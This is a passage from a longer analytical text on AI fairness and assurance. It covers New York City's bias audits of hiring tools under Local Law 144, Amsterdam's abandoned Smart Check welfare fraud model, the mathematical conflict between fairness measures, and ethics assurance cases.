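A defender of this view could appeal to universal human rights instead of local law. The alert would then count as malfunctioning in every country, whatever its government thought. But "functions correctly" would mean little more than "does something morally acceptable", and we would still need another term for whether the alert recognises Uyghur faces.

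That word could be "effective". The defender would say that the alert is effective but does not function correctly, which is consistent and would not mislead the investigator. But the defender would then be conceding much of the separable view, because testers can find out whether a system is effective without deciding whether it is acceptable. The two sides would still disagree about which of these questions should decide whether a system "works". This matters somewhat in practice because people rely on that word in contracts and test reports. If Huawei's testers had needed to consider human rights before recording that a function worked, they could not honestly have written that the Uyghur alert "passed".

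A more modest inseparable view would apply only to tools with a legitimate purpose. The bank wants to accept honest customers and the hospital wants to help sick patients. Discrimination defeats those purposes, so it makes sense to say their tools fail. An insurer that charges men and women different prices can still cover its costs, but it breaks a condition the law now places on how it may do so. The Uyghur alert has no legitimate purpose for discrimination to defeat, and people can object to it without showing that it malfunctions.

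## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

The legitimate purpose of software that screens job applicants is to find people who can do the job. New York City was the first place in the world to make employers audit such software for bias. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of each sex and race. It does not check whether the people selected can do the job, so a tool could get an excellent result by choosing applicants at random.

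### What Local Law 144 requires

The city enacted Local Law 144 in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. According to DCWP's guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to help employers decide whom to hire or promote. It applies to early screening as well as the final decision, but not to searches for people who have not applied.

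The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people reached on other grounds. An employer who gives a tool's score the same weight as an interview therefore needs no audit.

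The employer, not the vendor, must make sure an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The auditor does not need the city's approval. The employer then publishes a summary on its website with the source of the data, the number of applicants, and the results for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

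### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a tool advances 60 of the men and 21 of the women, the selection rates are 30% and 21%. The impact ratio for women is then 21 ÷ 30, or 0.7.

When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the overall median. This comparison can miss differences in who gets an interview. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) criticise the city's audits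 for using measures that do not reflect how employers use the tools.

American employers usually judge an impact ratio by the four-fifths rule. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact (the usual term for disparate impact in employment). The women's ratio of 0.7 is below that threshold, and the tool would have needed to advance three more women to reach it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Neither a ratio of 0.7 nor one of 0.9 is enough to establish whether a tool discriminates unlawfully.

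Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. DCWP tells employers that the law does not require "any specific actions based on the results". An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 can publish it and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

### Why a lottery would do well

If 6,000 men and 4,000 women apply to a large company and its software picks 1,000 of them for interview by lottery, it will choose about 600 men and 400 women. Both selection rates will be close to 10% and the impact ratio will be close to 1, well above four-fifths. Like the coin toss in place of the bank's document checker, the lottery treats the groups alike but is useless for its task. Raji and colleagues' complaint about work on fairness therefore also applies to this law.

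At a smaller company, the lottery might not even look fair. If 600 men and 400 women apply and the software draws 100 names, the ratio will fall below 0.8 about a quarter of the time by chance. An auditor may point this out, but the city has set no standard for statistical significance.

Real hiring tools can also fail at their task. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who tested an AI interview app by answering every question in German. The app scored her English competence 6 out of 9. If it overrated applicants from every group equally, its impact ratios would still be excellent.

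A good impact ratio can also hide discrimination. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group could do the job. The tool learned from the records of a mostly male workforce, so it can identify capable men but cannot tell capable women from other women. It picks 40 capable men and 40 women roughly at random, about 20 of whom are capable. The impact ratio is 1, but a capable man has an 80% chance of selection and a capable woman has about a 40% chance. An auditor can detect this only by knowing which applicants could do the job. The city's audit is worse at detecting bias because it doesn't check whether the tool works.

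Conversely, a tool that works well may have a poor ratio. A fire service's strength test might select women at half the rate of men and still be a good way to find people who can carry a casualty down a ladder.

### The older rule on job-related tests

When a selection procedure such as the strength test has an adverse impact, Title VII of the federal Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires the employer to show that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, call for a formal validation study to show this, according to Mondaq. The fire service might, for example, compare recruits' test results with their later performance in rescue drills.

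This is validation in much the same sense engineers use the word, and it ties the question of discrimination to the question of function. If two tests both had an impact ratio of 0.5, the employer could defend the one that predicts performance but not the one that predicts nothing. A supporter of the separable view can accept this rule because the two questions remain distinct. Unequal results oblige the employer to prove that the test works, but they do not mean that it fails. Under Local Law 144, an employer with the same results only has to publish them.

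However, the federal rule would not catch the lottery either. An employer has to justify a procedure only if it has an adverse impact, and a lottery with enough applicants has none. Neither does the tool that chose capable men and random women. The rule is good at exposing useless tests, but only those that exclude one group more than another.

Federal support for the rule is also weakening. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review.

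### What employers published

In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had published an audit and 13 had published a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published a notice.

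Wright and colleagues argue that nobody outside the companies can tell whether these numbers reflect widespread violations of the law. An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool has too little influence on hiring decisions to be covered. Two employers could use identical software and reach different conclusions about whether the law applies. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that a missing audit is not evidence of a violation. When they wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. The sample leans towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the city's job market.

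Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market break the four-fifths rule, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The tools with published results may have been fair, but clients may also have a financial reason to withhold bad results. Wright and colleagues calculate that the fines come to at most $547,500 a year. A published ratio of 0.6 could help somebody win a much larger discrimination case.

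Missing data can also make a tool look fairer than it is. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the reports omitted a fifth of all impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and the city does not let auditors infer it. For example, a tool might select 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and reject another 50 people who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the true ratio would be 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that, with missing data of this kind taken into account, tools could often breach the four-fifths rule.

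The audits also leave out age and disability. Consumer Reports cites a tutoring company that settled with the EEOC after the agency accused it of using software to reject women over 55 and men over 60. An audit under Local Law 144 would not have compared older applicants with younger ones.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test complaints that the Comptroller's staff phoned in to the city's helpline never reached the department. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on bias audits, add that the helpline told one caller to complain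 to the employer.

DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditors' independence, the data and how companies posted the results. All 32 had already published audits, so even a thorough review could not have caught employers that published nothing.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, whereas Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that the law allows proactive enforcement.

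Enforcement may become stricter. According to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a note by the law firm WilmerHale, the city has given DCWP more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the FTC and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

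Local Law 144 takes its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a form on which employers report the make-up of their workforce to the EEOC. In July 2026 the EEOC proposed in the Federal Register to abolish the form. If the form is abolished, the city could write the categories into its own rules, but employers might have less reason to collect the data.

### Is a narrow audit good enough?

A defender of Local Law 144 could sensibly argue that employers already have a reason to check whether a hiring tool works, because they pay for bad hires. They have less reason to check whether it is fair, so the law should focus on fairness. But employers see only the people they hire, not the good applicants they turn away. If nine applicants in ten could do the job, software that picked at random would fill about nine posts in ten with capable people, and the employer might never notice that it was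 useless. Narayanan also suspects that some employers buy such software mainly to cut costs, which would be another reason not to rely on their self-interest.

A better defence is that calculating an impact ratio is easier than validating a tool. The auditor needs to know only who applied, which groups they belong to and whom the tool selected. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that runs the tests the city requires. A validation study takes much longer, because somebody has to wait to see how recruits perform. It also depends on a measure of performance, and if that measure is a biased manager's rating, a tool that copies the manager's bias will look accurate.

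The law may also do good regardless of what the ratios show. Wright and colleagues criticize it but think it makes employers consider what their tools do and whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Dropping the tools does not necessarily reduce discrimination, because the recruiters who take over may be more biased than the software, and nobody has to audit their decisions.

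Narrow audits are only partly comparable. Every auditor uses the same formula, but employers can pool their data with companies that hire for different jobs, limit it to certain periods if they disclose this, or use test data when they have too little of their own. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also let auditors decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A ratio of 0.9 may therefore mean different things at different companies.

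The record so far suggests that the law is hard to enforce, mainly because employers can decide for themselves that it does not cover them and no public register shows who has complied, rather than because its test is narrow. Wright and colleagues recommend covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it carries, and putting all the reports in one place. The city could do both without asking auditors to judge whether a tool works. Adding a full validation study to the present law would raise employers' costs and give them another reason to decide that the law does not apply to them.

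The narrow audit is defensible as an inexpensive first check for one kind of discrimination, but people may think it covers more. Gerchick and colleagues recall that when the law took effect, some news outlets reported that companies now had to prove their hiring software was free of racial and gender bias. An applicant who reads that a tool has passed an independent audit could easily assume that the auditor checked whether it can identify good candidates. The city could correct this at little cost by requiring employers to publish, next to the impact ratios, any evidence they have that the tool predicts job performance, or to state that they have none, as an employer using a lottery would have to do.

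## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare fraud model

New York's law makes employers publish how a hiring tool treats different groups, but not whether the tool works. Amsterdam set out to test both before letting an algorithm screen welfare applicants. Between 2019 and 2023, city staff built Smart Check, a model that selected applications for investigators to examine. They found that it was biased and removed much of the bias, but a different bias appeared when they tried the model on real applicants. The city ended the project in November 2023.

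Outsiders know an unusual amount about what happened. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few independent evaluations exist of the systems governments actually use. But Amsterdam gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law stopped the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters sent tests for officials to run on the real data. The reporters had to trust the totals they got back, and officials could not exactly reproduce some of their own earlier results. However, the totals largely matched the city's internal reports, and the city was unlikely to have invented figures that made its model look so bad.

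### What the city wanted

Dutch officials had good reason to be careful with fraud algorithms. The national government had used one to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had also used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

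The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is the fullest account of Smart Check. A caseworker reads each welfare application in Amsterdam and can pass it to investigators. They may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced, and her money may arrive late. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's decision about which applications to investigate, so that investigators would bother fewer people and find errors in a higher share of cases.

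According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), officials intended the model more to keep vulnerable applicants out of debt than to catch fraudsters. Anyone who receives too much has to pay it back, and the city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

### How the model scored applications

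The developers chose an explainable boosting machine. This model adds up a separate contribution from each piece of information about a person (and sometimes from pairs of them), so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, including the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of addresses on file. It did not use gender, nationality or age, and the developers tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. Smart Check labelled applications that scored above 0.56 "investigation-worthy".

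The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam pointed out that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to repeat them. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. The sample also differed from the population the model would screen. More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

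According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged case was worth investigating, a second investigated it, and a third, in another department, decided whether to refuse it. The city also trained staff not to rely too heavily on the model.

### Experts approved and welfare clients refused

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. City staff also completed assessments of its effects on privacy and human rights.

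In late 2021, city staff presented the model to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. The council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. According to a summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of possible fraud. It also thought the city was processing too much personal data to find a small share of irregular applications, and it objected to the use of algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control.

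The developers followed the council's advice on the model's design, removing age and other variables that might discriminate. They continued to develop the model even though the council had advised against having one.

### The first results

City staff first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 30% more likely to wrongly flag noncitizens than Dutch citizens, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

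The team then ran the same test on their caseworkers, which governments rarely do before they automate a decision. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the other direction. They were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens and women.

Whether a model is "more likely to wrongly flag" a group depends on the measure used. The table gives four that Lighthouse Reports calculated for the original model.

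| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Everyone flagged, out of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | People wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | People wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | People wrongly flagged, out of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

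The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the last, because flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong. A Dutch applicant under investigation and a non-Dutch applicant whose form had no errors could each use the same results to show that the model treated their group worse.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share. Officials reasoned that needless investigations do harm, so each group should bear an equal part of that harm. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it mainly reflected the model's efficiency.

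This is a sensible reason, but the measure doesn't account for how many people in each group had done nothing wrong. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones in this data needed investigating. If the developers had cut the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to 13.7%, the same as for Dutch applicants, those mistakes would all have fallen on the 40% of non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong. Of that group, 34% would have faced a needless investigation, compared with 26% of blameless Dutch applicants. The model would have been fair by the city's measure, but a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have been about a third more likely to be wrongly flagged than a blameless Dutch one.

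### Why the measures conflict

The team could not avoid the choice by equalising everything, because the measures are mathematically linked. Four quantities describe how a yes-or-no screening tool treats a group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who really have the property that the tool looks for, such as an application that needs investigating.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who really have it. It equals one minus the false discovery rate.
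- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the property whom the tool misses.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the property whom the tool flags anyway.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* have the property. The tool finds a fraction 1 − FNR of them, so it correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) people. Of everyone it flags, a fraction PPV are correct and a fraction 1 − PPV are mistakes, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistakes for each correct flag. Multiplying the two gives the number of people wrongly flagged: *pN*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. The false positive rate is this number divided by the number of people without the property, which is (1 − *p*)*N*. The *N* cancels, leaving

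FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in each of two groups, so its flags are equally reliable in both and it misses the same share of cases. If the base rate is 0.5 in the first group and 0.4 in the second, the false positive rate is about 43% in the first and 29% in the second.

The reason is easier to see with counts than with rates. Suppose the first group has 1,200 members and the second has 1,500, so 600 people in each have the property. In each group, the tool correctly flags 390 people and wrongly flags 260. The wrongly flagged people are 260 of the 600 who should have been left alone in the first group, but 260 of 900 in the second.

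The equation accounts for the mathematical part of Wang and colleagues' objection to promises of fairness. Better software can narrow the gap between groups in false matches from police face searches without making anyone worse off. But no realistic improvement would remove the conflict between these measures while the base rates differ.

Researchers worked this out because of a dispute over COMPAS, an American score for predicting reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of the white ones. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score.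 COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that the scores were about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica's own figures support this, since 63% of the Black defendants with medium or high scores reoffended, as did 59% of the white ones. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by Flores and colleagues, concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown racial bias. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) then published the equation above and explained how both sides could be right about the numbers. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equally reliable scores had to produce unequal error rates.

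In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They considered three requirements. The first is that a score should mean the same thing in every group, so that among people given a 30% risk, about 30% in each group have the property being predicted. The second is that people who have the property should get the same average score in every group, and the third is that people who don't have it should too. A method can meet all three requirements only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close only if one of those conditions nearly holds.

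The proof applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement. The same conflict between measures of fairness therefore affected Amsterdam's caseworkers as well as the model, although nobody had asked the caseworkers to choose a measure.

For Smart Check, these equations use the recorded base rates. If caseworkers had wrongly labelled many non-Dutch applications as worth investigating, their errors caused some of the difference between 60% and 47%, and better labels would have made the conflict smaller. The hospital algorithm's racial gap also shrank when researchers replaced a bad label. But Amsterdam could not tell how much of the difference between its two rates was real.

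### Changing the weight of past cases

The developers tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data, which means counting some past cases more heavily than others. Among cases that had needed investigating, they gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western applicants. Among cases that had not needed it, they did the reverse.

Suppose the data hold 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 40 and 60 needed investigating. The developers could count each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, which makes 50 in each group. They would then weight the remaining 60 Western applicants down and the remaining 40 non-Western applicants up, also to 50 in each group. The weighted data show no link between nationality and needing investigation, so a model trained on them is less likely to raise a person's score for traits that are common among non-Western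 applicants.

Reweighting the training data is a reasonable correction if past investigators were biased, but if the two groups did differ, it makes the data misrepresent the population. The calculation is the same in both cases, so the decision to reweight depended on a belief that investigators had been biased, or on a judgement that equal burdens mattered more than accuracy.

The attempt succeeded by the city's measure. People with Western and non-Western nationalities now had almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the reporters that the team could continue "because it was fair". The city wrote in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

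However, the difference in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, as expected from the equation. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and that gap grew too. The city had not checked whether applicants had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had written to warn officials that reweighting might remove the bias against migrants as a whole but leave a bias against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. The problem is partly practical, because each further division leaves fewer people in each group, until tests can't distinguish a real bias from a chance result.

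### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Nobody has established why. The reweighting may have overcorrected for applicants who differed from those in the old records. The new pattern also resembles the caseworkers' bias, though this may be a coincidence.

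Chance could explain part of it. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in 13. The city's own summary calls the bias analysis inconclusive. That is a defensible description of results like these, but it offers little reassurance, because the pilot was too small to either prove discrimination or rule it out.

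The accounts of how well the model performed disagree more sharply. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. In its summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the city states that the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports published its data and methods, whereas the city's summary contains no figures, so the reporters' account is more convincing. But their comparison is also limited, because by their account the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the two were not directly compared on the same applications.

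Some of the poor performance was probably easy to fix. More than half of the cases used to train the model needed investigating, and Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. With a higher threshold, the model would have flagged fewer people and made fewer mistakes, but this might not have removed the differences between groups.

### Why the city stopped

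In early November 2023 de Zwart formally advised the city to stop. He argued that the model would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot, although the team had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city council agreed with his decision the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost around €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

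The official reason was that the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. No screening method could meet that condition if it is taken literally. If groups differ in their base rates, any realistic method will be unequal on at least one common fairness measure, and a critic can always point to that measure. The condition makes sense only if the city chooses a measure, sets a limit on the gap between groups, and runs a pilot large enough to detect a gap of that size.

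The caseworkers did not have to meet the condition. The city went back to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch citizens. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that going back was also a decision, though people did not treat it as one. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

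### Choosing a measure before calling it a failure

Anyone who says that Smart Check failed because it discriminated has to specify a measure. The original model discriminated against non-Dutch applicants when judged by the false positive rate, but against Dutch applicants when judged by the false discovery rate. Both results were calculated correctly, and more testing would not have shown which was right. Chouldechova argues more generally that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

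This is a problem for the inseparable view, but it doesn't refute it. Its defenders can reply that a city should choose the measure first and write it into the specification. A tester could then check it like any other requirement, such as a rule that the bank's tool must be correct for 90% of the people in each ethnic group. Amsterdam did more or less this. But the requirement rests on an ethical judgement that somebody made before the tests began. Amsterdam's officials cared most about sparing people needless investigations. Another city might worry that its investigators would stop taking flags against one group seriously, and could reasonably choose to make flags equally reliable across groups.

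Once a model is finished, testers can follow the separable view by reporting every measure and letting politicians decide which one matters. This worked less well while Amsterdam was building its model, because the developers needed a target before they could reweight the data. City councillors heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, after the team had chosen its measure and adjusted the model to fit. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, later said that the city had never set a policy on what it meant by bias or when it thought profiling was justified.

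The choice of fairness measure matters less when two groups have similar base rates, because a model can then do fairly well on all the measures at once. People with different ideas of fairness can also agree to replace one model with another that makes fewer mistakes of every kind about every group. The conflict between measures is serious when the recorded base rates are far apart and every mistake harms somebody, as with welfare investigations.

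### Whether joint review worked

Amsterdam's project can be read as a success for doing assurance and ethical review together. The same team tested the model for accuracy and bias, compared it with the people it would replace, and consulted those it would affect. When the live results were bad, the city stopped after 1,600 applications, whereas the authorities in the childcare scandal had continued for six years.

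Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits such systems, largely agreed with Berkers's criticism of the return to caseworkers. He asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. He thought finding a workable system takes trial and error, and somebody has to bear the consequences of the errors. A supporter of the function-first view could add that the reporters' findings on performance were enough to end the project, even without agreement about fairness.

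However, most of the review, including the impact assessments, had failed to stop the model. The data protection officer, the Personal Data Commission and Deloitte approved it, and the reweighted version passed its tests. The reviewers had better evidence than most, but it came from past applications. Only the live pilot exposed the new problems, and by then the model was already harming real applicants in the way Chen described.

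The other reading is that the welfare clients had raised the main question in March 2022, and that no test could have answered it. The Participation Council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone's data through an algorithm was disproportionate. Suppose a good model caught 20 of the 30 fraudulent applications in every thousand and wrongly flagged only 10% of the honest ones. Investigators would then pursue 97 honest people. A tester can supply both numbers, but she can't measure whether catching 20 people is worth investigating 97 others. The answer would not change if the 97 came from every ethnic group in perfect proportion.

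Courts can also treat this as a separate question. *Applied and Filtered* cites a 2020 ruling by a court in The Hague that SyRI, a national system for identifying possible welfare fraud, was unlawful because it violated the right to respect for private life.

Some of the council's objections were of a different kind. Its complaint about the use of age concerned the design, and the developers could act on it. It also predicted that the algorithm would add little value, which the pilot partly confirmed. De Koning thought that the council would never have accepted Smart Check, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. That may be true, but someone who objects to a system's purpose can reasonably remain unpersuaded by good test results.

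One study suggests that safeguards do not persuade many benefit recipients either. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, offering them a right to appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic opposition to it.

The city's later *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* (openresearch.amsterdam) advise staff to make clear at the start what citizens can influence, and warn that some decisions will go against citizens' advice. If the city had followed this in 2021, it would have had to tell the Participation Council whether stopping the project was an option. The city abolished the council in January 2024 because, according to the official notice (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), an evaluation had found that the council system was not working properly. The notice does not mention Smart Check.

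De Zwart suggested that the city could instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. The same fairness measures would conflict, and the developers would still have to choose one. But a person the model selected by mistake would receive an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

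## Putting ethics into the assurance case, or into a separate office

Amsterdam's officials had accuracy tests, bias measurements, impact assessments and the advice of welfare clients, and they had to reach an overall judgment from all of it. Safety engineers organise such mixed evidence in an assurance case. Several groups of researchers have recently tried to build assurance cases for ethics too, so that one argument covers both how a system performs and whether using it is acceptable. Governments face a similar choice about whether their staff should review both questions together or in separate offices.

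### How an assurance case is built

An assurance case supports its main claim, such as that an aircraft is safe enough to fly, with narrower claims and evidence such as test reports. It must also state its context, meaning the system, use and conditions the main claim covers, and give an argument for why the evidence supports the narrower claims and why those support the main claim.

Suppose the developer has retrained the bank's document checker. A fragment of the new assurance case might look like this.

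| Part | What the bank writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The tool does not refuse honest applicants from any ethnic group too often |
| Context | Applicants photograph a passport or identity card with a phone. "Too often" means more than 10% of a group's genuine documents |
| Argument | Each group needs its own test, because an average can hide a high error rate in a small group |
| Narrower claim | The tool wrongly marks at most 10% of the minority's genuine documents as suspect |
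| Evidence | In a test of 1,000 genuine documents from the minority, the tool wrongly marked 60 |

Setting the case out like this lets a critic see which step to challenge. If the testers used clean office scans, the figure of 60 is correct but is weak evidence of how the system handles blurry phone photographs. Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, call the missing link between evidence and claim the warrant, a term from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In their example, a knock at the door is good evidence that your friend has arrived only if you were expecting her at that time.

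The 10% limit appears in the context, and no test result supports it. If the bank had set the limit at 25%, even the original tool, which refused 23% of the minority's genuine documents, would have passed. With an assurance case, the bank still has to judge what limit is acceptable, but it must write that judgement down where others can question it.

According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), safety cases were also designed for systems that follow a specification and behave the same way each time, which AI systems often don't. The paper offers templates for AI that include an explicit baseline for comparison. The bank, for example, might compare the tool with the clerks who used to check documents by eye.

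### A template for ethical acceptability

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York, long a centre for this work, developed a widely used notation for drawing assurance cases as diagrams. In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) use this notation for a reusable template that puts ethics at the top of the case.

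Their top claim is that using the system will be ethically acceptable for its intended purpose and in its intended context. They count a use as acceptable if the people it affects could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system. This test comes from the social contract tradition in philosophy, particularly the work of T. M. Scanlon. Someone will object to almost any decision, so an objection defeats the claim only if a person could still make it while sincerely looking for an arrangement that others could also accept.

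A justice argument directly supports the top claim. It aims to show that the system distributes benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy equitably among everyone it affects. Three further arguments supply the information for this:

- The argument about benefits identifies who gains from the system, and how.
- The argument about harm identifies who might suffer and how the organisation has reduced the risk.
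- The argument about autonomy covers people's ability to make their own decisions and keep some control over the system.

An argument about transparency supports all the others. It should show that reviewers can find out how people made decisions about the system and how it produces its outputs.

Porter and colleagues regard safety as part of ethics, because avoiding harm is an ethical aim. They put discriminatory bias in the argument about harm, next to physical injury. They acknowledge that people usually see discrimination as an injustice and that it does not always cause harm, but they find it more practical to treat bias as a hazard and leave wider questions of fairness to the justice argument. An assurer would then look for biased errors much as she looks for faulty brakes. She would not need to decide whether a biased system "works", because the bias counts against the top claim either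 way.

### A robo-taxi as an example

Porter and colleagues illustrate the template with an imaginary driverless taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide.

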